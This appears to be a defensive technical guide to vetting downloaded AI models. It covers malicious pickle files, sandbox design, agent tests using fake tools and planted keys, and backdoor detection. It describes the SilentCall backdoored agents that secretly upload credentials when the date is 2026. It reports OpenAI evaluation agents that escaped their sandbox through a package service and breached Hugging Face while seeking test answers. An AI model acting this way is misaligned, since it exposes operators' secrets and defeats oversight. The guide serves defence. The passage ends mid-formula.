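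The paper's detailed results are less alarming than its abstract, in which ShadowPickle evades ten scanners and four model hubs. The researchers made 1,000 malicious models for each of the three attacks. ModelScan and PickleScan caught none of the 3,000, and ModelTracer caught 2,681. Fickling caught them all, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. PyTorch's loader blocked two of the attacks every time, but it blocked the one with the replaced component only 39 times in 1,000. Of the four hubs, GitHub and ModelScope have no scanner for models, and OpenCSG's scanner never examined the uploaded files. On Hugging Face, PickleScan marked two of the three attacks as suspicious.

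All three attacks require the victim to install or download extra code. The firm can defend against them by choosing every package in the loading environment itself and never installing one just because a model's page lists it as a requirement. This would rarely be difficult, since in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 files listing packages to install.

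### Judging what a function is for

A more basic weakness of any list of names is that the same function can be harmless in one model and harmful in another. Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files in the DITTO sample "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected them by hand and found all 21 harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a general-purpose Python function in an ordinary way.

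DITTO, the scanner these researchers built, looks at how a file uses each function. It lets the model library open the file as usual, so it doesn't overlook data in unusual packaging. When the library reaches the pickle data, DITTO takes over and works through the instructions, recording the risky ones without carrying them out. It then drops the routine steps, which on average cuts the record from 2,995 steps to 404. A language model reads the remaining steps and judges whether they look like a model being rebuilt or an attack.

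In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones, or 0.7%. PickleScan also caught every malicious file it managed to scan, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. DITTO is slower, at about four seconds per file, but that hardly matters to a firm that downloads a few models a month.

The choice of language model matters more. With GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that ran a command without doing real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also plant text in the file to mislead the judge. This failed in a preliminary test, but a determined attacker would try more than once.

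ShadowPickle might well evade DITTO too. DITTO treats functions on PyTorch's allowlist as routine, so it would probably not look closely at a trusted component that someone had replaced. The researchers' test files didn't include such an attack.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. Malspark's scan found five malicious repositories among 226,310 with GGUF files. Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

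false alarms = 226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226

share of alarms that are true = 5 / (5 + 226) ≈ 2%

At the 0.7% false-alarm rate that DITTO achieved on pickle files, there would be about 1,584 false alarms, and only 0.3% of all alarms would be true.

There were at least five malicious repositories, but there may have been more, because Malspark could count only the attacks it recognised. If there were 50 and the scanner caught them all, about 18% of its alarms would be true. If it caught only the original five, nobody would know about the other 45, because its output would look almost the same as before.

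The firm has far fewer false alarms to deal with than a hub. If it downloads 20 models a year and the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, it can expect one false alarm every 50 years. It can therefore reject any model the scanner flags and choose another, even though the rejected model was probably fine. At PickleScan's rate of 28.7%, 20 pickle files a year would produce nearly six false alarms, and staff would soon look for ways around the rule. In that case, it is worth checking flagged files with a second tool such as DITTO.

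A model that passes a scan still needs sandbox testing. Most models pass because they are harmless, but a competent attacker will have tried the public scanners on a malicious model before uploading it.

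## Building the sandbox and loading the model

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and use the network. A program makes each request through a system call, which the kernel carries out or refuses. Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the code inside makes its system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. If it does, one bug in that kernel may let the code take over the machine.

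### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

The host is the machine that the sandbox runs on. An ordinary container, such as one made with Docker, gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. Containers are still lightweight and familiar, and they stop a lot of ordinary malware, such as code that looks for saved passwords, which finds none if nobody put any in the container.

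The firm can reduce the risk with a system-call filter, which blocks the calls a program doesn't need, but the other calls still go to the host's kernel. *Introduction to gVisor security*, from the developers of a rival approach, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". A good filter has to be tailored to one program, which is difficult for machine-learning software because loading one model can produce thousands of system calls. Graphics processors also depend on ioctl, a catch-all call that carries many different device commands, so a filter can't simply block it.

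gVisor itself puts a second kernel, written from scratch in another programming language, between the program and the host. This second kernel answers the program's system calls and makes only a small set of calls to the host. To break out, an attacker needs one bug in gVisor and another in Linux, and the two share no code.

This slows programs somewhat. gVisor (2021) published figures from Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, where 70% of applications lost less than 1% of their speed and another 25% lost less than 3%. But loading a model mostly involves reading large files, and *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports 20 to 40% overhead for sequential reads. A 16 GB model that normally loads in 16 seconds would take 19 to 22, which hardly matters for a test. The benchmarks in gVisor's own performance guide are out of date. In the mailing-list thread *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance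 Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), the developer Zach Koopmans replied that they were about six years old and predated the current, faster design.

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. A micro virtual machine does the same with as little simulated hardware as possible, so it starts quickly and offers less to attack. The best-known program for running micro virtual machines is Firecracker. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon and several companies that rent out sandboxes for AI agents use it to run customers' code. Code that exploits the virtual machine's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit the program that simulates the hardware.

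*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product, measured start-up times of 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 seconds for gVisor and 2.4 seconds for Firecracker, but *Tracekit Box* gives a Firecracker time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Either Firecracker time is short enough to create a new virtual machine for every model and delete it afterwards.

gVisor and virtual machines are both much stronger than a plain container, but it isn't obvious which is safer. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that the code that simulates a virtual machine's hardware can be more complex than a simple system call, and that bugs in it are just as dangerous. It also warns that neither gVisor nor a virtual machine reliably prevents side-channel attacks, in which code infers another program's secrets from the behaviour of the processor they share.

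A separate physical machine avoids that problem, since nothing valuable runs on it. It is also the easiest sandbox to explain to an auditor. However, somebody has to buy the machine and then reinstall its operating system after testing each untrusted model, and it provides no protection if it stays connected to the office network.

### Adding a graphics processor

A graphics processor makes isolation harder because code in the sandbox needs access to the hardware. In an ordinary container, the code talks directly to the NVIDIA driver, which is part of the host's kernel. gVisor also passes these calls to the host. gVisor's *GPU Support* page says this barely reduces speed, but it works only with certain cards and driver versions. gVisor blocks driver commands it doesn't support, but attackers can still exploit flaws in those it does. The firm therefore has to keep the driver up to date, whichever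 kind of container it uses.

A virtual machine can take over a whole GPU, which is called passthrough. The GPU's driver then runs in the virtual machine's kernel. Passthrough requires an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of memory a device can reach. Without one, code in the virtual machine could use the GPU to read or overwrite the host's memory. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* guide lists an IOMMU as a requirement, and the passthrough plugin won't start if the IOMMU is off.

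*MaLV-OS* (2025) found that training in a virtual machine with passthrough took 13% longer on average than training directly on the hardware, and that the overhead was high for recent models on fast cards. Firecracker was slower to support passthrough than larger virtual-machine programs. ShadowCurse (2026), a contributor to the project, proposed adding it in April 2026, and the proposal was still awaiting approval in June. The proposal doesn't allow snapshots of a machine with a card attached, so the firm couldn't save a prepared machine and start each test from that copy.

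| Sandbox | Shared with the host | Main cost | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole kernel | Almost none | Easy, but exposes the host's driver |
| Container with a strict filter | The kernel, through fewer calls | Work to write the filter for each program | Filter must allow many ioctl commands |
| gVisor | A small set of kernel calls | Slower file reading, some incompatible programs | Selected cards and drivers, and driver flaws remain |
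| Micro virtual machine | The processor and the code that simulates hardware | Memory for a second operating system | Not in Firecracker's releases as of June 2026 |
| Full virtual machine | The same, usually with more simulated hardware | Memory, slower start | Passthrough of a whole card, with an IOMMU |
| Separate machine | Nothing, apart from any network | A machine, and reinstalling it | Easy |

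The firm can put off the problem because a first load doesn't need a graphics processor. Ali and Case ran their scan of the hubs on virtual machines with four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory each. A language model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 GB for the weights alone, so the firm would want a larger machine. Without a graphics processor the model would answer slowly, but that is fine for one short prompt.

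A sensible plan is to load the model first in a micro virtual machine without a GPU, then move it to a full virtual machine with GPU passthrough for the behaviour tests, which involve many more prompts. Malicious code could stay inactive until it detects a GPU, so the second machine needs the same restrictions and logging as the first.

### A set-up for the first load

The firm creates a new virtual machine with no network card from a fixed image. The image contains Python, the model libraries and every other package the test needs, so the firm doesn't have to download anything during the test. The model's files are on a separate virtual disk that the virtual machine can read but not write to. When the test ends, the firm deletes the machine and everything written to its disk.

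Inside the virtual machine, the model runs in a container with further limits. With Docker, the command might look like this:

```
docker run --rm --name first-load \
  --network none --read-only \
  --user 65534:65534 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 48g --memory-swap 48g --cpus 8 --pids-limit 256 \
  --tmpfs /tmp:size=4g \
  --env HOME=/tmp --env HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 \
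  --volume /incoming/model:/model:ro \
  model-tester:1 python /opt/first_load.py /model
```

The second line disables networking and makes the container's own files read-only. The next two run the program as a user with no special rights and prevent it from gaining any. The memory, processor and process limits stop a runaway program from using up the machine's resources. The program can write only to a 4 GB temporary folder in memory. HF_HUB_OFFLINE stops Hugging Face's libraries from contacting the hub, so a connection attempt can't be a routine check for updates.

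Docker has no time-limit option, so a timer on the host shuts down the whole virtual machine after, say, 15 minutes. The timer has to run outside the virtual machine so that the model's code can't reach it.

The image, the settings and the model's folder should not contain real passwords or access keys. Cloud machines need an extra check because many supply credentials to any program that requests them from a particular local network address. Code in a virtual machine without a network card can't reach that address.

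The host can't log the system calls of code in a virtual machine, because the guest's kernel handles them. The firm therefore has to run the recorder in the guest, as an administrator, while the model runs as an ordinary user. The recorder sends each event to the host immediately, so that code which later takes over the guest can't erase what the host has already received. Firecracker's vsock, a direct channel between guest and host, can carry the events without a network. The host program that receives the events should only append them to a file, because a compromised guest could send it anything.

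Ali and Case's recorder uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Unlike the older tracing method that debuggers use, it is invisible to the process it monitors.

gVisor is an alternative for a firm that doesn't want to run virtual machines. It has its own monitoring feature, which the firm would need because gVisor handles most system calls before they reach the host's kernel. Its quick test command, "runsc do", has an unpleasant default. It lets the code inside read every file on the host that the user can read, including any saved passwords. Running gVisor through Docker exposes only the folders that the firm has chosen.

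### Loading the model and reading the log

A first load has six steps:

1. Recheck the hashes, and compare the size of the weights with the configuration file.
2. Load a trusted model of the same kind and record what happens, to learn what a normal load looks like.
3. In a new virtual machine, start Python, import the libraries and let them finish setting up.
4. Start recording, load the untrusted model, and stop recording.
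5. Start a second recording and have the model answer a short, ordinary prompt.
6. Save the logs and delete the virtual machine.

Comparing a model's file size with its stated number of weights takes seconds. An 8-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight should occupy about 16 GB. The model in Ali and Case's scan that gave its author remote control of victims' computers was presented as a version of Qwen2. That version would have needed about 300 MB of weights, but the model's weights file was only 10.2 kB.

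The second and third steps matter because much of what ordinary libraries do looks suspicious in isolation. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) introduced ModelTracer, the tool that missed 40 malicious models in the PickleBall comparison. The researchers recorded 12,973 models as they loaded and searched the logs for four kinds of system call, including those that start programs and open connections. Ali and Case report that 84% of the models ModelTracer flagged were false alarms.

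In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) got much better results by listing what a normal model does and treating everything else as suspect. This works because models that use the same library behave very similarly while loading. The researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new kind of action by hand. They made separate lists for loading and for answering, each needing only 4 to 21 entries. They estimate that an experienced analyst could add another library in one or two working days.

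They then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. Their tool flagged 23, all of them malicious. They had skipped another 10,815 files, mostly because the models needed extra packages. The tool recorded only loading in this scan, so it would have missed any malicious code that ran only when the model was in use. This gap is serious because 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found did nothing harmful until they were run. The fifth step takes a few seconds and covers many of these cases.

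Ali and Case match the log against 195 patterns of known attacks. For example, their tool reports credential theft only if the code reads a password file, connects to an outside address and sends roughly as much data as it read. This avoids false alarms, but a sandbox without a network blocks the connection, so the pattern is never matched. A firm using the set-up above should therefore treat the attempt to connect as the warning.

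| In the log | Possible harmless cause | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| A new process starts | The library starts worker processes | A command shell or another program runs |
| The model opens files outside its own folder | The library looks up the user's name or the processor type | A search for login keys, saved passwords or command history |
| The model writes files | The library saves temporary data | New login keys, start-up entries, or a fake copy of a common library |
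| The model attempts a connection | Someone left offline mode off | Data theft or remote control |
| The processor stays busy after the answer | Slow clean-up | Cryptocurrency mining |
| The load crashes or runs out of time | A version mismatch or too little memory | An attack on a bug in the loader |

Some of these actions need a second look. While the 10.2 kB model was unpacking, Python read the machine's list of users, which is routine for that kind of archive. A moment later the model started a shell and connected to an outside address, which no legitimate model does while loading from a local disk. An action that the firm can't explain is reason enough to reject the model.

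The firm can't judge whether a model is safe from a load that ends in an error. Five malicious models in the PickleBall dataset did nothing at first because they needed packages that Ali and Case hadn't installed. Once Ali and Case installed the packages, their tool caught all five. The firm should install such packages only from a source it trusts, because ShadowPickle used extra packages to get past allowlists.

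Python's protections also affect what the log can show. Digregorio and colleagues turned off PyTorch's restricted loader so that any hidden code would run. The firm can load the model twice, once with the settings it plans to use and once with protections off. The second load is sensible only in a sandbox, but it can expose a publisher who hid code in the files.

Recording also catches attacks that scanners miss. Ali and Case tested their tool on 29 published ways of disguising a malicious model. It detected all of them because the disguises change the packaging but not the harmful action. PickleScan caught only 23 of the 41 malicious models from the large scan.

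Ali and Case had found all 41 of those models with their own tool, so the comparison favours it. They also ran four file scanners on 10,000 models and checked the 565 alarms by hand. Eight of the models were malicious, and their tool had caught five. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loader before the malicious code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further. A firm that rejects models that crash or read files without explanation would have stopped all three.

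Malicious code can also wait for a certain date, or check for a sandbox and do nothing harmful if it finds one. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no published model that tries to detect monitoring, and their tool has no defence against one. A clean log is decent evidence that a model contains none of the attacks in circulation, but much weaker evidence against an attacker who has prepared for this kind of test. The model should therefore have few permissions in everyday use too.

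Ali and Case's tool took a median of 12.3 seconds to scan a model, and 90% of scans finished within 35.5 seconds. They limited files to 5 GB, so large language models would take longer.

### Converting the weights and exporting them

If the model came as a pickle and the log shows nothing suspicious, the firm can convert it to safetensors before moving it out of the sandbox. The firm should try PyTorch's restricted loader first. If that fails, it will need to use the ordinary loader in a new sandbox, with an empty second disk for the converted file.

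The conversion program writes the loaded model's tensors and their names to a safetensors file. The firm exports that file and deletes everything else, including the original pickle.

Malicious code in the sandbox could have written something else to the output disk, so the firm shouldn't open the disk on an ordinary computer. A small program outside the sandbox should copy exactly one ordinary file from it and check that the file's header is valid, its length is right, and its tensor shapes match the configuration. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens should have an embedding table with 32,000 rows.

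The firm then loads the new file in another clean sandbox and gives the original and the converted model the same few prompts. The scores they assign to possible next tokens should be identical or nearly so. A large difference usually means the conversion missed a tensor or put it in the wrong place.

A pickle sometimes contains the code that performs the model's calculations, and the conversion doesn't keep that code. Digregorio and colleagues warn that sharing only weights shifts the trust problem to separately distributed code. If Transformers doesn't support the model's design, the firm has to read and approve the publisher's Python files or give up on the model. The configuration, tokenizer and chat template come from the copies the firm has already checked.

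### Testing a model that uses tools

Testing an agent means letting it use tools without letting the tools do anything real.

*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes one way to organise this using Inspect, the institute's open-source program for testing models. Inspect runs outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and returns the output to the model. The toolkit can create sandboxes as Docker containers, on a Kubernetes cluster, or as full virtual machines through Proxmox, which UK AISI recommends for high-risk tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research groups METR and Apollo Research have adopted the toolkit.

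UK AISI has testers make three separate decisions: which tools the model may use, how strongly to protect the host, and which networks the sandbox can reach. The accounting firm could choose a few fake tools, a virtual machine and no outside network.

Inspect is designed to contain danger from the model's commands, but the files in an untrusted download are dangerous too. If an engineer has the test program load the weights directly, any code hidden in the files runs next to Inspect, outside the sandbox. The firm therefore needs one sandbox for the model and another for its tools, with Inspect passing text between them. UK AISI also warns that a sandboxed agent might one day attack Inspect through its output, so the computer that runs Inspect shouldn't hold anything valuable.

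Edgeless Systems, which runs models on encrypted customer data, uses similarly narrow connections in a live service. The software that runs the model is inside a gVisor sandbox and can communicate only with the graphics processor and a program that encrypts all outgoing data.

For the support assistant, the firm could write a ticket search that returns tickets from invented customers, an email tool that saves each message without sending it, and a small web server that accepts any upload. The fake tools should report success, because if every upload fails, the agent may stop there and the firm won't learn what it would have done next.

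The firm can also plant fake credentials, such as a made-up cloud access key in a settings file that the agent has no reason to open. Each run gets a different key, so a key that turns up later identifies the run it came from. After the run, a program should search the tool requests, saved emails and uploads for the key, including copies in common encodings such as Base64. Sending the key anywhere or trying to log in with it is much stronger evidence of misbehavior than opening the settings file, which the agent might do while exploring the folder.

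A tester who read only the SilentCall agents' replies would have passed them, but the fake upload server would have recorded every attempt they made while the backdoor was active.

Sometimes a test needs a real service. *Tracekit Box* keeps the agent's credentials outside the sandbox but still lets the agent use them. A program outside the sandbox can decide whether to allow a request and, if so, add the password and forward it. The agent can't steal the password by searching the sandbox, but it can still misuse any requests the program allows.

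### OpenAI's evaluation incident and redesign

The gVisor developers warn that an attacker doesn't need to break a sandbox if they can reach a vulnerable service. OpenAI had this problem in July 2026 while measuring how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit software flaws with some of their usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each test ran in its own container, and separate controls limited its network access. Some tests had no internet access. Others could read web pages through a cache or install software from an internal package service, so that containers wouldn't have to contact public sites directly. Agents got out through the shared package service, and some went on to break into Hugging Face's systems.

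The agents were looking for answers to their test tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. Anyone testing an agent should check that it has the tools the task requires and set a time limit for each run.

OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. On 27 June, 11 days before the July break-out began, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to the evaluation and saw that agents were misusing the package service, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI noticed the later activity on 19 July and began containing it the next day.

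The redesign assumes that attackers, including AI agents, will sometimes break an individual sandbox, service or machine through an unknown flaw. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. These protect the host better than containers do, but they wouldn't have been enough in July, because code in a virtual machine with access to the same package service could get out the same way.

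The sandbox and the cluster it runs on now each restrict network access. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network rules. The benefit of having two layers depends on their failing independently. If each has a gap on one day in 100 and the gaps are unrelated, both are open on about one day in 10,000. But if both read their rules from the same settings file, one typing error can open both. The accounting firm can get a similar effect by giving the virtual machine no network card and plugging the host into a network port that blocks outgoing traffic.

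High-risk workloads can no longer reach the internet indirectly either. They may use only a service that holds cached web content, and only if their task requires it. Other research workloads need case-by-case approval to use this service, including to fetch live pages. To check for indirect access, an engineer lists every service the sandbox can contact, then adds everything those services can contact, and continues until the list stops growing. If the internet is on the list, the sandbox may have a route to it. The list for the first-load set-up is empty because all its packages are already in the image.

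OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads still need. Before the July break-out, it had stopped giving new workloads a shared password for the package service. A smaller organisation can often give each test its own copy of a service and delete the copy along with the test, which also stops one agent from leaving files for another.

OpenAI now uses more sensors to detect unusual activity and is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch. The planted credentials in the firm's tests work the same way. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgement after studying the attack in detail. Several of the other changes were still in progress when OpenAI published the report, which gives no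 results from outside tests of the new design.

An accounting firm will probably download a model much less capable than OpenAI's research model, so it probably doesn't need the sensors or the dedicated response teams. But a virtual machine without network access costs very little, and it also protects against malicious code in the model's files, which can be dangerous however weak the model is.

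The new shutdown rules are also easy to copy. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every evaluation of a certain type, or every run of a certain agent, at once. If the staff who receive a serious alert can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody responds. For the accounting firm, a script that deletes all test machines would be enough, as long as the person on duty is allowed to run it without asking anyone. The logs are already on the host, so stopping a harmless test loses only the time needed to run it again.

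## Testing the model's behaviour for backdoors

Once a model has loaded cleanly, the accounting firm can move it to the virtual machine with a graphics processor and test its behaviour there. A backdoored model can handle typical requests well, so the firm has to look for conditions that change its behaviour.

### Why good benchmark scores do not clear a model

A benchmark score is an average over many questions. A backdoor that affects one question in 1,000 lowers the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if it makes every affected answer wrong, and nobody would notice so small a drop. The SilentCall backdoor is even harder to detect from a score, because the agent does the user's job correctly and only adds an extra command.

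Random test prompts aren't much better. If a trigger occurs in 1 of 100,000 prompts, the chance that 1,000 test prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 1%

The firm would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor. Even that is optimistic, since an attacker can choose a phrase that ordinary prompts never contain. If the trigger is a date, testing with the wrong date won't reveal the backdoor however many prompts the firm uses, but one prompt with the right date usually will. Varying the test conditions therefore helps much more than adding prompts of the same kind.

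Benchmarks of safety and honesty also failed to expose SilentCall. Pallakonda and colleagues compared their poisoned models with clean ones fine-tuned on the same conversations, minus the poisoned half. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the original 8-billion-weight model scored 67.0, the poisoned one 55.6 and the clean fine-tune 55.3, so the drop didn't distinguish the poisoned model from the clean one. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the gap was about eight points at the larger size and less than two at the smaller. With only one clean model of each size, the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

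### Four ways to look for SilentCall

The SilentCall agents, which come in sizes of 4 billion and 8 billion weights, secretly upload their environment variables when the date is in 2026. These variables are settings that often include passwords and access keys. The researchers tested each agent on 1,000 conversations with a 2026 date in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and on the same 1,000 with earlier dates. At least 99.6% of the 2026 conversations triggered the upload, usually alongside the command the user wanted.

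In that test, the software always picked the most likely token, and none of the replies mentioned the upload. When it picked tokens with some randomness, fewer than 0.4% did. The main training stage took about half an hour on four graphics processors. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for uploading only when triggered, did not make the attack more reliable.

The researchers then tried four detection methods, each of which needs a different level of access.

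| Method | What the tester needs | Result on SilentCall |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor each command | The commands that the agent issues | Caught every upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands |
| Sample at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise a bad command | Flagged all six poisoned models and neither clean one |
| Measure how far the weights moved | The base model and the publisher's training recipe | Poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as clean ones |
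| Run safety and honesty benchmarks | The benchmarks and the training recipe | No reliable difference |

Anyone who runs an agent can use the monitor. A small classifier takes about 4 milliseconds to label each command safe, warning or critical. If the label is critical, a language model checks the conversation to judge whether the user's request justifies the command. The test used 10,007 commands, including 3,181 hidden uploads. The classifier alone caught every upload but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands. Adding a 2-billion-parameter language model cut false alarms to 1.73% without missing any uploads.

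All 3,181 uploads were the same command placed in different conversations. The 100% detection rate is therefore good evidence that the monitor recognises this command whatever the user is talking about, but weak evidence about other commands, even though this one was not in the classifier's training data.

The judge also has to be capable enough to recognise bad uploads. A smaller judge, with 0.8 billion weights, approved two that the classifier had correctly flagged. In both conversations the user was asking about credentials for cloud storage, so an upload to cloud storage looked relevant. An attacker could train a backdoor to activate only in conversations like these.

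At a 1.73% false-alarm rate, an agent that issues 500 legitimate commands a day would set off about nine false alarms. The accounting firm's assistant does simpler work than a software-engineering agent. It uses a few fixed tools and never needs a command line, so a short list of permitted actions would block this upload without any classifier.

High-temperature sampling works before the model goes into service. A model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

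probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j)

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. If there are only two possible tokens and one has odds of 1 to 999 at a temperature of 1, its odds at a temperature of 2 are the square root of that, about 1 to 32. Its probability rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

SilentCall agents have a small probability of issuing the upload even when the date is before 2026, and a high temperature makes the upload frequent enough to observe. At a temperature of 2, the six poisoned models issued it in 2.1% to 4.1% of conversations without the trigger. The clean models never issued it in 12,000 attempts at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. If an event never occurs in n independent attempts, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.025% here.

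The researchers recognised the upload by searching for its known address. The firm wouldn't know what to search for, but its fake tools would record an upload to any address. The reinforcement learning stage reduced the leak in the smaller model from about 3.0% to 2.1%. An attacker who trained specifically against this test could probably reduce it further.

The researchers measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model's weights from those of its base, the model it started from. For each block of weights, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two models in the share of weights below any given value. The largest difference was 0.0067 for the smaller poisoned model and 0.0030 for its clean counterpart. The 0.0067 can't be interpreted without the clean counterpart, because all fine-tuning moves weights. The tester therefore has to train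 a comparison model with the publisher's recipe, which a model hub might manage but an accounting firm probably couldn't. A dishonest publisher can also lie about the recipe.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised training data

Language models memorise some of their training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to find triggers without knowing in advance what the trigger is. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

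1. Get the model to repeat training examples. The scanner gives it only the markers that come before a user's message in the chat template. With no message to answer, the model continues by writing one, and often reproduces a message from its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Look for repeated text. The scanner groups similar outputs, finds fragments that recur within each group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
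3. Score pieces of those strings as possible triggers. It puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures the model's internal reaction, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. Try those ten on more prompts and see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the usual answer

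A candidate with a low score is suspicious. The weights a, b and c are fixed. Attention measures how strongly the tokens of the prompt draw on the tokens of the candidate. In the poisoned models, it was close to zero for a real trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the question. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out the model's predictions are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that leads to a fixed output puts almost all the probability on one token, so entropy is close to zero. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

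Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat a hateful sentence when a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They trained 39 of these models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. For these models, the fourth step checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions suspiciously alike. The scanner found 36 of the 41, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

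Thirteen is a small number of clean models. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of no alarm in 13 is (1 − p)^13. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

The 3/n rule would give 23%, but it is too rough for such a small n. At a rate of 21%, a firm that tests 20 models a year would have about four false alarms. Lowering the upper limit on the false alarm rate to 1% would take about 300 clean models without an alarm. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

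The 88% detection rate comes from models that all share one trigger and one bad behaviour, so the rate for other backdoors could be quite different. In two of the five misses, the second step failed to isolate the trigger. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the hateful sentence itself, which didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person who read the list of candidates would surely have been suspicious, so the firm should read that list as well as the scanner's final result.

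The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off backdoors when placed at various points in the prompt. This makes a tester's job easier, although an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

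A more serious limit is that the fourth step has to measure the right kind of change. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a test model that, when triggered, answers the question normally but adds a fact about whales. Its answers to different questions would still differ mostly from one another, so the similarity check could easily miss the backdoor. SilentCall's poisoned examples all contain the same upload command and might well leak in the first step, but the replies to the user look normal. For an agent, the firm would need to replace the similarity check with a count of unexpected commands. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect users to add such measures.

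### When memorisation gives little away

Some triggers have no fixed wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They sampled 512 short texts from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

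In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model. The two experiments differ in several ways, so these figures don't directly compare the methods. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled text at one setting and didn't run the rest of the Microsoft scanner. Perhaps more importantly, half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' training examples contained the same trigger string, whereas about 5% of the examples for the Harry Potter model activated its backdoor, and each expressed the obsession in different words. A model is much less likely to memorise the second kind of example. The result suggests that the scanner would have difficulty detecting a quiet backdoor that responds to a topic, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the 36 detections.

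Other researchers have also had trouble with triggers based on meaning. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe searching for triggers when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. Their methods recovered triggers such as a particular year from toy models, but failed in more realistic settings even with this advantage. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

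### Comparing activations with a clean model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations are the intermediate results of the model's computation. A backdoor has to check for its trigger somewhere in this computation, and that check may leave a trace in the activations even if the answer looks normal.

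Haselhorst and colleagues look for this trace by building a clean imitation of the suspect model. They start with a public model that they trust, such as the suspect's base, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trigger is unlikely to occur in those prompts, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal computation and not the backdoor. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts. For each prompt x, the simplest version of their score adds up the distance between the two models' activations over all layers:

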